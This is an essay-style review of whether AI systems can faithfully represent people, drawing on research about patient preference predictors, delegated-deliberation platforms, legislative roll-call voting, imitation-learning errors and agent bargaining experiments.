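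Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients whose answers were generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in survival, health side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of another 20. It was right only 53% of the time after five examples and 64% after ten, so a patient would have to answer quite a few questions before its predictions were useful.

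Neither test used a patient's own writing. When Earp and colleagues published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* in April 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their version.

### Are other people's choices the right evidence?

Some critics think statistics about similar people are the wrong grounds for a decision about S. On a strong version of this objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to S. D. John, anyone deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence the patient would have used. S might have thought about her religion or the strain on her husband, but she is very unlikely to have asked what most women of her age prefer.

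The personalised predictor is partly a response to this objection, because it would learn from what S herself wrote. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubt that this would work. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, they warn that the model could express the most common view in its original training data in the patient's favourite phrases, and her family might mistake that view for her own. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem. They say developers can reduce it by changing how strongly the model learns from personal data, but can find out how well this works only by testing.

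They also suspect a double standard. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying she would want tube feeding but never learned why. Doctors would accept his report without asking him to reconstruct her reasoning. The same reply can apply to statistics. If he used a survey to help guess what she would want, the survey would be his evidence, but he would act on it because the choice was hers. A rule against such evidence would sometimes make him more likely to give her treatment she would have refused. The objection is therefore a good reason to look for personal evidence first, but a weak reason to ignore other evidence when no personal evidence is available.

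### Is a forecast a decision?

Another objection applies even to a predictor that is always right. Starke and Jox argue that respect for a patient's autonomy depends on how someone reaches the decision and on who makes it. In their view, only another autonomous person can fully respect that autonomy. They also think it unrealistic that anyone could disregard a predictor known to be more accurate. Letting the surrogate have the final word therefore wouldn't help much, because the prediction would determine the decision in practice.

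Surrogates seem less worried, as long as they stay in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. The interviews can't show whether surrogates would overrule a prediction when a mistake could lead to a relative's death.

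The argument also depends on what autonomy means. Benzinger and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, distinguish autonomy as authenticity from autonomy as sovereignty. Authenticity requires only that decisions fit the patient's preferences, so a more accurate predictor would improve it. Sovereignty requires the patient to take in the information, weigh the options and decide. Neither a predictor nor a relative can give an unconscious patient that opportunity, so if the objection rules out predictors on this ground, it seems to rule out surrogates as well.

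A surrogate whom the patient named is an important exception, because the patient made that decision herself while she still could. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock make a similar point about advance directives, the documents in which people state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. They call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", because signing one is a way of deciding as well as evidence of what the patient wants. By contrast, even an excellent forecast that an investor will sell her shares is only evidence of what she will do, and does not carry out the sale.

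Funer and Hempeler use this argument to rank the grounds for a decision. Doctors should first follow what the patient expressed in advance, then what she would probably have wanted, and finally what would be best for her. They place even a highly accurate predictor on the second level. They accept that it may be useful there, but think developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success. Few people write directives, and a literature review they cite found no evidence that planning ahead made patients more likely to receive the care they wanted.

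### Agents that users can correct

Most voters and investors could correct a predictor of their choices, though an unconscious patient can't. Low and Duys's main complaint about digital twins, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is that they don't allow this correction. Whether a twin is built from someone's personal data or from a single survey, that person has no way to step in if it gets them wrong or if they change their mind. Low and Duys propose "AI-delegated deliberation", in which people's agents take part in discussions without them but return to them for revision. To try this out, they built Habermolt, the public platform on which agents' opinions turned out to be unusually alike.

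On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges the memory sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks the statements all the agents have proposed. A voting rule then selects the winning statement. When a new statement appears, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent updates that ranking. Users can edit the memory, opinions, statements and rankings at any time, and the platform recalculates the result.

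Low and colleagues analysed 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the opinions were so similar that the agents are unlikely to have described all of these users well. Agents with longer memories didn't produce more distinctive opinions. Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. That was true of most discussions on the experimental platform, as it is of most votes by small shareholders.

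To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions. A language model uses the agent's memory to choose the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. This can catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but not a mistake in the memory itself. If an investor makes an exception for her own industry and the agent's memory doesn't include it, the agent's votes in that industry would still look consistent with its memory.

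She could look for errors herself by checking votes at random. If her AI voted wrongly on ten of a hundred proposals and she checked ten votes, she would have about a one in three chance of finding no errors. She would do much better by checking the ten votes that mattered most to her, if she could recognise them from a list.

Corrections also had limited effects on Habermolt. When a user revised an opinion, the agent usually updated its memory, which changed what it wrote later. The opinions it had already given in similar discussions stayed unchanged unless the user found and corrected each one. The platform also couldn't distinguish a user who was correcting a mistake from one who had changed their mind. This matters for accountability, because only a mistake is a reason to re-examine the agent's past work.

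Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the discussions. Two language models judged whether each statement represented a user better than a simple summary of everyone's opinions did. The platform's own method beat the summary in 62% of GPT-5.4 mini's clear verdicts and 93% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily someone could act on them. Statements from a model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but they beat the summary in 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's clear verdicts and 87% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Because the two judges differed so much, their scores are a poor substitute for asking the users.

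Low and Duys accept that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them. Habermolt lets users correct their agents, but accountability depends on users doing so.

### Would consent in advance be enough?

A person could appoint an accurate predictor before it was needed. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people might state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a named surrogate or a statistical prediction. A patient who chose the prediction would have authorised it much as she might have authorised her sister, so overriding her choice out of respect for her autonomy would be odd.

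This would also answer an objection from the philosopher Jakob Mainz, who argues that people can have strong preferences about how others predict their wishes. Someone might not want doctors to infer her views on life support from her Facebook posts, even if the inference were correct. Earp and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that any early use of a predictor should require explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or from someone authorised to consent for her.

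However, S must actually have consented. Earp and colleagues' predictor would estimate both which treatment a patient wants and how she would like others to make the decision, so it might predict that S would have agreed to its use. If S had to appoint the predictor to give it authority, this prediction wouldn't be enough, because the predictor's authority would rest on its own output. Her family could still treat the prediction as evidence of her wishes, as they would an old letter.

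Earp and colleagues (2024) list four options for patients who never consented: ask the surrogate for consent, use only public information, go ahead anyway, or don't use the predictor. They take no position on which is right. Going ahead is easiest to defend for a patient who has no family and no directive, since doctors must do something and a rough idea of her wishes is better than none. It is much harder to defend for a fund that wants to vote on behalf of investors who haven't replied, because the fund could abstain or ask them again.

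Another proposal is to have the predictor draft a directive while the patient is well, so that she can approve or edit it. Her approval would make the forecast her own decision, and her edits would show where the predictor had gone wrong. But if she signed the draft without reading it, her signature would add little to the forecast. The small number of revisions on Habermolt suggests that patients could often sign without reading, although people may take more care over a document about their own death.

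Consent can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could have predicted. A patient who can no longer decide can't withdraw her consent, and doctors usually can't learn whether the prediction was right, because she may die or recover with different views. Directives and named relatives have the same weakness, but a relative appointed to oversee the predictor could at least overrule it in response to something new. An investor is better placed than the patient because she can dismiss her AI before the next shareholder meeting if she finds out how it has been voting.

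## Whether a record of choices shows what the principal wants

An investor can compare her AI's votes with what she wants, but the AI has less information because it usually learned from her earlier choices. Those choices depended partly on what she wanted and partly on her circumstances, such as who was pressing her, which proposals reached the ballot and what she expected other people to do. A proxy that copies her choices will also copy the effects of those circumstances. One that looks for her reasons may mistake pressure for conviction, and a trustee may start from the wrong idea of what she values. Even a proxy that she appointed and can correct could cite her record to defend a bad vote.

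Political scientists have tried for decades to separate these influences in legislators' votes, with mixed success.

### Party pressure

Suppose a Democrat's own opinions would put her at 0.2 on a left-right scale, just right of centre. Her party's leaders press her on every vote, hard enough that she votes as an unpressured member at −0.3 would. A spatial model will place her at −0.3 and predict her votes very well, but no one could tell from the voting record that pressure from her leaders moved her 0.5 to the left.

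Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, shows the same problem algebraically. With party pressure, the probability of a yea becomes

Φ(βx − α + δ)

Here δ is the leaders' push towards yea, α is β times the cutting point, and Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If leaders push on every vote, the votes determine only the difference between δ and α. An α of 1 with a push of 0.5 gives the same predictions as an α of 0.5 with no push. As with reward inference, telling δ and α apart requires information from outside the votes, in this case which votes the leaders cared about.

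Snyder and Groseclose (2000) assumed that party leaders don't press members on lopsided votes. They estimated members' positions only from votes on which the winning side had more than 65%, then checked whether adding party membership to those positions helped predict the close votes. It often did. In the House of 1977–78, about 56% of close votes showed a party effect.

Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, argue that this method finds party pressure where there is none. Snyder and Groseclose fitted a straight line to the relationship between a member's position and vote, but spatial models imply an S-shaped curve. The line errs in opposite directions for members on the left and right, so adding party labels improves the fit even if no leader has pressed anyone. When Cox and Poole simulated a legislature without party pressure, the method found a party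 effect on 209 of 500 votes. With a curve instead of a line, the share of close votes showing a party effect in 1977–78 fell to 28%.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) compared a model that gives each party its own cutting point with one that uses a shared cutting point. If leaders change how their members vote, a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideal point will sometimes vote differently, and the model with separate cutting points should fit better. It fitted only slightly better, which suggested that party discipline had little effect. Poole rejected that interpretation in his paper with Cox, because constant pressure would already have moved the ideal points, as it did for the Democrat at −0.3. Separate cutting points can therefore improve the fit only if pressure varies from vote to vote.

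Cox and Poole test for that variation by comparing the gap between the parties on each vote with the gap that the ideal points predict. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans vote yea, a gap of 60 points, but the model predicts 45. If chance rarely moves the gap by more than 6 points, the leaders probably pressed harder than usual. Chance alone would produce a gap this unusual on about 5% of votes, and the actual share was higher in all but one House between 1877 and 1999.

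On a stricter count, however, the evidence of pressure disappears between 1897 and 1909, when "czar" Speakers dominated the House. Cox and Poole suggest that pressure may have been consistently high, which their test can't distinguish from no pressure. A proxy trained on votes from those years could have been very accurate while treating the Speaker's demands as its principal's opinions.

Between 1973 and 1999, pressure on House members seemed heaviest in votes on procedure and organisation. In a one-dimensional model, some 20 to 40 members voted differently when electing the Speaker, regulating committees or adopting House rules than they would have on an ordinary bill. Adding a second dimension reduced the figure for procedural and organisational votes to between 4 and 12, so much of what looked like pressure could have been disagreement about something else.

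### When the leader changes

Fowler (2026), in *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?*, compares how the same members vote under different leaders, which avoids having to guess which votes the leaders cared about. If a party replaces a conservative leader with a moderate one and its members start to vote more moderately, while members of the other party facing the same bills do not, the new leader is a likely cause. Fowler applied this method to about 14 million individual votes from 1941 to 2020, and measured each leader's ideology from votes that leader cast before taking the role.

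On average, members moved by 39% of the difference between the old leader and the new one. If the new leader's earlier record was 10 percentage points more conservative, members became almost 4 points more likely to cast a conservative vote. Members moved by about 60% of the difference in the House and 16% in the Senate.

A party might choose a moderate leader because its members have already decided to moderate. Fowler found little sign that members were shifting before the leader changed. The 1965 contest for leader of the House Republicans, which Gerald Ford won over Charles Halleck by 73 votes to 67, allows a more direct check. The ballot was secret, but later interviews and Donald Rumsfeld's tally of expected votes indicate who supported whom. Republicans who served under both leaders became 13.7 points less likely to cast conservative votes under Ford, and Halleck's supporters shifted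 about as much as Ford's.

Senate Republicans had no leader between 7 September 1969, when Everett Dirksen died, and 24 September, when they elected Hugh Scott to replace him. In the nine Senate votes held in between, they were about 10 points less likely to cast a conservative vote than they had been under Dirksen. They also voted more moderately than they later did under Scott, who was himself a moderate. Nine votes are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that moderate leaders mostly just put less pressure on their members.

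This is better evidence of pressure than the earlier studies could provide, because it can detect pressure that applies to every vote, as long as that pressure changes with the leader. But it is an average, so it doesn't show how far any particular member's record departs from her opinions.

The leaderless votes also don't simply show what members wanted. Fowler describes two legislators and two bills, each of which needs both their votes. Suppose each bill is worth 5 to one legislator and −1 to the other. If they vote separately, each opposes the bill she dislikes, and both bills fail. If a leader can make them support both, each gains 4. Either legislator would be tempted to break the deal once her own bill had passed, so both have reason to want a leader who can punish them, even though that leader will pressure them to vote for a bill they dislike.

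### What reaches the floor

Leaders also shape the record by choosing what members vote on. If a compromise on immigration never comes to a vote, the record won't show which members would have supported it.

In *Congressional Agenda Control and the Decline of Bipartisan Cooperation*, Harbridge compares roll calls with cosponsorship, which lets members put their names to a bill whether or not it reaches the floor. Majorities of both parties agreed on about 80% of final votes on House bills in 1973, but on 40% in 1994. Yet members cosponsored bills with the other party at roughly the same rate as 30 years earlier. Bipartisan bills still became law, but increasingly by voice vote, which leaves no record of who supported them. A proxy trained on roll calls alone would therefore tend to represent its principal as more partisan than she is. Cosponsorship isn't a pure measure of her opinions either,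 because members from competitive districts have an incentive to look cooperative.

The agenda also changes over time. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016) studied conflicts over African American civil rights since 1877 and warn against comparing members' scores across periods without considering what the votes were about. Two members who served decades apart and have the same score may have wanted very different laws.

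Many of the bills that do reach the floor have no chance of becoming law. In January 2011, a new Republican majority in the House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, knowing that the Democratic Senate and Obama would stop them. They held dozens more such votes. When Republicans controlled the whole government in 2017, they settled for removing the tax on people without insurance. If members generally voted differently when a bill could become law, a proxy trained mostly on symbolic votes would fail to predict the votes that mattered most.

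In *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, Gray and Jenkins (2022) tested this for the eight years of Obama's presidency. They counted a vote as credible if it was on final passage and the bill had a realistic chance of becoming law, such as an emergency spending bill or one of the many bills that had already passed the other chamber with enough support from both parties. They estimated members' ideal points once from the 582 credible votes and once from all the others, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of estimates.

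The correlation of 0.97 is high partly because the two parties are far apart. Using the spreads that Gray and Jenkins report for the House, the correlation would be about 0.87 even if members' order within each party on credible votes were unrelated to their order on the rest. An overall correlation of 0.97 implies one of roughly 0.77 within parties. Members' positions on the two kinds of vote are still very similar, but there is more room for individual differences than the overall correlation suggests.

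The clearest differences were among Senate Republicans, who varied about 50% more on credible votes than on all votes. On credible votes, Susan Collins of Maine was indistinguishable from Ben Nelson, a moderate Democrat. Gray and Jenkins suggest that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, held his members together to obstruct Obama's agenda, but that their differences emerged when a bill might pass. In a similar comparison for the Eisenhower years, the differences were again mostly small, though moderate House members looked somewhat more extreme when symbolic votes were included.

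These results support using members' voting records to predict their votes more than using them to infer what members are trying to achieve. Gray and Jenkins point out that members may vote consistently because they care about being seen to take a position, whether or not the bill becomes law. Party pressure could also affect credible and symbolic votes alike, in which case comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

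### One dimension or many

A single left-right dimension predicts recent votes in Congress very well. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) shows that polarised parties would produce the same result even if members' opinions on taxes, abortion and farming were far more varied than a single outlook would imply.

To see why, suppose there are two issues, members' opinions on them are unrelated, and every bill gives both equal weight. If the parties don't differ, a model that knows only a member's opinion on one issue predicts about 75% of votes, as on Koford's disc. Now suppose the parties move apart on that issue until their averages are four within-party standard deviations apart. On a bill that splits the chamber evenly, party membership alone now predicts about 92% of votes. Members care about the other issue as much as before, but it rarely changes how they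 vote.

Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 simulations of a legislature whose 101 members had separate opinions on one to 20 issues. The parties differed on at most four issues. They then applied W-NOMINATE to 525 votes from each simulation. Without polarisation, one or two dimensions fitted the votes as well as they fit real Senate votes only if members had separate opinions on few issues. When the gap between the parties was like that in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, one dimension fitted the votes that well even if members had separate opinions on 15 issues.

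When Aldrich and colleagues analysed each simulated party separately, they recovered roughly the right number of dimensions. In the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the trend towards a single dimension is striking when both parties are analysed together, but it almost disappeared when they analysed each party separately. The real Senate looked more like a simulation with many dimensions and growing polarisation than one with a single dimension, though they note that this comparison is not a formal test.

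In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) applied optimal classification to votes from 1955 to 2008, dividing them by bill or policy area instead of by party. Voting on individual bills was usually complex, and the left-right dimension looked more dominant as they pooled more votes. Some of this complexity could be overfitting, since few roll-call votes are held on a single bill. But a proxy also has to vote on one bill at a time, and a legislator who agrees with her party on the bill as a whole may want something different on an amendment.

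### Voting in order

Members may also vote against a bill they want because they expect others to pass it. Clerks in the Senate call the roll alphabetically. Suppose a bill needs one more vote, and only Senators Adams and Young have yet to answer. Both want the bill to pass, but each would rather be on record against it. Adams votes no, knowing that Young will then have to vote yes to save the bill. A proxy that learned from these votes would conclude that Young wanted the bill and Adams didn't.

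In *Backward Induction in the Wild*, Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018) found that senators early in the alphabet were less likely to vote with the majority of their party than those at the end, which fits this story. In an early version of the paper, Spenkuch (2014) explains that changes in the Senate's membership shift the voting order more or less at random, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the order from the senators' opinions. According to the American Economic Association's *Rejecting the party line* (2018), the effect was strongest on close votes and absent in the House, where members vote electronically.

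It now looks doubtful that this happens often. In *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, Zelizer (2025) found no such effect in the Senate between 2013 and 2022, in the House, or in three state legislatures. A more sensitive test in the Senate also found no effect, and repeating the original analysis raised doubts about its results. Zelizer then compared senators' votes on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades with their constituents' preferences, and found no case in which a senator cast a deciding vote against those preferences. Protest votes are a better-documented example of strategic voting, because members have often explained them.

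### The legislator as a proxy

A legislator is herself a proxy for her constituents, so an AI that learns to represent a district by imitating its legislator will also copy the votes she cast against what her constituents wanted.

In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka measures how common such departures are among state legislators. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a new law. Matsusaka compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 of these laws, in ten states, with the referendum results in their districts. The legislators agreed with the district majority 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They agreed 79.6% of the time on laws that voters upheld and 48.8% on laws that voters repealed. Agreement on ordinary laws is probably higher than 66.3%, because citizens tend to challenge laws they dislike.

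Agreement depended mostly on the legislator's ideology. Legislators agreed with the district majority 92.9% of the time when their ideology put them on the same side, but only 27.9% of the time when it put them on the other side. Legislators from competitive districts were no more likely to follow their voters, and those barred by term limits from running again were only slightly less likely to.

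Some of these departures were not mistakes about what voters wanted. In 2000, Alaska's legislature allowed hunters to use aircraft to hunt wolves, less than four years after voters had banned the practice. Every legislator could look up how their district had voted on the ban, yet about half voted against the position their district later took in the referendum that repealed the new law.

Party pressure may explain some of the departures that Matsusaka attributes to ideology. The ideology scores largely separate Democrats from Republicans. Legislators whose ideology conflicted with their district's views were also much less likely to vote with the district when a bill was close to failing, which is when party leaders most need votes. This pattern on close bills did not hold in every test.

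A more accurate imitation of these legislators can be a worse representative of their districts. Consider the votes on which a legislator's ideology conflicts with the district majority. A perfect imitation would agree with the district 27.9% of the time, just as the legislator does. An imitation that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to what the district wants, would agree with it slightly more often:

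0.9 × 0.279 + 0.1 × 0.721 = 0.323

Burke would reply that some votes against the district's opinion reflect good judgement, and Matsusaka's figures can't show which of them served the district. An AI trained on legislators' votes would copy the good and bad departures alike. The same problem would arise if a fund used its manager's past votes to train an AI to represent its investors.

Checking whether a proxy responds to changes in its principal's opinion won't reliably expose this problem. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, gives the example of two governments that both start with a minimum wage of $11. In the first place, citizens wanted $10 and now want $11, so the wage matches what they want even though the government does nothing. In the second, citizens wanted $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. It has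 responded perfectly to the $1 change in opinion, but the wage is still $3 higher than citizens want. In the referendum data, too, the more responsive group of legislators did not reliably agree more often with its voters.

### Separating wants from constraints

The most useful evidence comes from watching the same person choose under different constraints. The changes of leader that Fowler studies are one example, and his review of earlier research includes two more. Members of Congress who switch parties vote differently afterwards, and members of the US House who later sat in the Confederate House, which had no parties, voted differently there. Neither comparison isolates the effect of party, because a member may switch when her district is changing, and the Confederate House differed from the US House in much more than its lack of parties.

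Evidence about the constraint itself also helps. Ramey uses party leaders' speeches on the House floor to identify the votes they cared about and the side they wanted members to take. Between 1989 and 2014, Republican leaders spoke on about 4.7% of roll calls and Democratic leaders on 5.9%. Leaders can press members without making a speech, so this measure probably misses some pressure, but it doesn't depend on the votes it is meant to explain. Scores based on votes alone can miss even open rebellion. In January 2015, 25 Republicans voted against John Boehner, their party's Speaker, and 23 of them had party loyalty scores at least as high as those of his supporters.

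Researchers can also compare legislators' votes with what they say elsewhere. Fowler cites evidence that legislators' answers to candidate surveys barely change over time. If a member's votes shift with a new leader while her answers stay the same, pressure explains the shift better than a change of mind does. But candidates know that voters may read their answers, which constrains what they say in the surveys too.

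An AI proxy, unlike these researchers, could ask the Democrat at −0.3 how she would have voted if her leaders had taken no position, if the ballot had been secret, or if her vote had decided the outcome. It would also need to ask which of those answers to act on. If she hopes for a committee seat that her leaders control, she may want her proxy to keep voting with them, at least until she gets it.

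## Whether accuracy survives when the proxy acts

The Democrat at −0.3 can tell her proxy how far to give in to her leaders. Once it starts voting for her, though, the leaders will respond to its votes instead of hers, and it may receive offers and threats that she never did. Accuracy tests usually don't detect this, because they compare predictions with choices in situations that the predictor did not help create.

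### Errors that lead to more errors

Suppose a proxy negotiates a climate bill for a legislator and makes 20 choices in a session, each of which depends on what came before. It learned from her past negotiations, and in the situations she reached herself, it makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. If it accepts an amendment she would have refused, the talks take a course she would never have taken. The proxy has no examples of what she does there, so it may keep making mistakes.

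Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If an imitator errs at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the person reaches, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be on the order of

εT²

For the climate negotiation, that is 0.01 × 20², or 4 mistakes. If the 20 choices were independent, the expected number would be 0.01 × 20, or 0.2.

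The figure of 4 is a worst case in which all the imitator's errors come at the start. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps could mean a 20% chance of a mistake on the first step and none on the others. If a mistake on the first step makes all 20 choices wrong, the expected number of wrong choices is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and the imitator never recovers from it, the expected number is about 2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous answer. A mistake there makes later answers wrong only until a second mistake cancels it, but the expected number is still 1.9.

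The remedy from Ross and Bagnell's group starts by training the imitator on the person's own record and letting it act. The trainers then ask the person what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the record, retrain the imitator on all of it, and repeat. The record then includes situations that follow the imitator's mistakes. If some available imitator does well on this larger record, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, the number of decisions. The group tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

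A legislator could answer such questions about simulated negotiations before the real ones began, but there would be many. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to T, so if a 20-step negotiation took 20 rounds, she would have 400 choices to make. The benefit also depends on whether she could repair a mistake by taking over right after it. If she could get the talks back on course within a few steps, each mistake would do little harm. If the proxy has made a binding promise, the harm may last for the rest of the session, and the guarantee can be no better than the original one.

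The extra questions are not always necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ordinary behavioural cloning can also keep mistakes from growing faster than in proportion to T, provided that training heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the person did, the person chooses consistently, and the imitator can represent her way of choosing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem returns when no available model can represent her. Standard training can then produce a model that drifts further from her as the sequence gets longer, even though a better one was available. A standard spatial model cannot represent a protest voter, for example, and no proxy can represent a legislator who decides partly on the basis of private conversations it knows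 nothing about.

Most of this doesn't matter for a small shareholder, because her vote on one proposal almost never affects which proposals come next. Her AI's errors simply add up, so a 1% error rate means 0.2 expected mistakes in 20 votes.

The votes stop being independent if the AI learns from its own output, for example by saving a mistaken vote in its notes as evidence of what she thinks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related weakness when they had language models look up the number assigned to each word in a series and keep a running total. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect. Reasoning may help the investor's AI less, because the AI can't work out her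 opinion from a false note the way a model can recalculate a total.

### How much the principal cares

A proxy that can bargain as well as vote needs to know what its principal would give up to win, in addition to which side she is on. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, explain that trading votes gives a voter more influence on the issues she cares about most, in return for less influence on the others. If someone scored a proxy against its principal's opinion of each bill, a vote like the one for the dam in Koford's example would count as an error, even though it was part of a deal she wanted.

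To trade votes well, a proxy needs to know more than the principal's priorities. A trade helps her only if the traded votes change the results, and its value also depends on what everyone else does next. Casella and Macé discuss an example from Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), in which three legislators vote on six bills. Without trading, every bill passes by two votes to one, and the six together are worth 2 to each legislator.

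Legislators 2 and 3 then notice that each of them strongly opposes a bill (worth −4) that the other only mildly supports (worth 2). They trade votes and defeat both bills, so each avoids a loss of 4, gives up a gain of 2, and ends up 2 better off. But legislator 1, who valued each bill at 3, loses 6. The other two pairs can make the same kind of trade.

| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
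|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parties gain from each vote trade when they make it, yet everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had traded. Three proxies that knew exactly how much their principals cared about every bill could produce this result if they looked only one trade ahead. Casella and Macé find more promising results for systems that let voters move votes between their own decisions, for instance by saving a vote from a minor question for a major one. A proxy could do that for an investor without bargaining with anyone.

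### Thirty agents in one chamber

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a live attempt at this kind of bargaining. A week after Hall's students trained their agents, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on three contested shareholder proposals, chosen because they had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could vote, make public statements and offer other agents tokens for their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the promised vote whatever the agent did later. The students could read their agents' reasoning on a private screen but could not intervene.

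One agent traded well by selling its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and using the many tokens it received on the two proposals that mattered more to him. The student won the class's token contest and said this trade matched his preferences better than anything else in the run. Nobody had told the agent to trade across issues, and Hall and his co-authors acknowledge that the trade may have been a fluke.

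Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences. It found no one to make a deal with, and the student saw no clear reason in its log for any of its votes. A third agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She wondered whether she had taught it her views but not how strongly she held them.

Many of the agents also kept offering tokens to agents that were already voting their way, even though they could see a running tally. This can make sense when an opponent can make a later offer, because buying more than a bare majority can then be cheaper, as Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities*. Suppose a lobby needs two of three indifferent legislators, and a rival will spend up to $10 to stop it. If the lobby buys only two, the rival has to win back just one, so the lobby must pay each about $10, or $20 in all. If it buys all three, the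 rival has to win back two, so $5 each is enough, or $15 in all. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), people playing the lobbies bought extra votes much as the theory predicts.

In Hall's chamber, a binding deal with a friendly agent would at least have kept anyone else from buying its vote. But the students who watched saw no sign that the agents were reasoning this way.

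The class ran the simulation only once and without a comparison, such as the students playing for themselves or the same agents voting without tokens. It therefore illustrates what can go wrong, but some of the result may have been chance. In the earlier test, the agents matched their students on 62% of votes. At that rate, an agent has a 5.5% chance (0.38³) of getting all three proposals wrong. The chance that at least one of thirty agents does so is about 82%, so the agent that reversed its student's preferences may have been no worse than the rest. The tokens also had no value outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

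Almost all of the agents also lacked information about what their students would trade away and what they would refuse to trade under any terms. The students had mostly told them where they stood on various issues. More practice at predicting yes-or-no votes would not have supplied the missing information.

Agents can also create a chamber unlike any their principals have known. In another of Hall's experiments, Claude agents with conflicting goals had to divide a pool of tokens and could write their own constitution as they went. Over twelve sessions the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and nearly all the agents' debates were about procedure. A record of someone's votes on policy would be little help to an agent deciding how to vote in such a chamber.

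### Agents that buy and sell

In a market, an asking price gives an agent at least a rough idea of how much its principal values an item. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each agent worked from an interview of less than ten minutes and never asked its principal to approve a deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. Of the employees asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

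One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had predicted his taste correctly, but he had no use for a second board. If it had only ranked snowboards by how much he would like them, the same prediction would have counted as a success.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no items actually changed hands. In two of the four versions, each agent had an even chance of running on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

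The employees with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to a more hostile market, and Anthropic says it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way. Still, the results cast some doubt on the view that principals can keep proxies in line by correcting or dismissing them, because people can't respond to losses they don't see.

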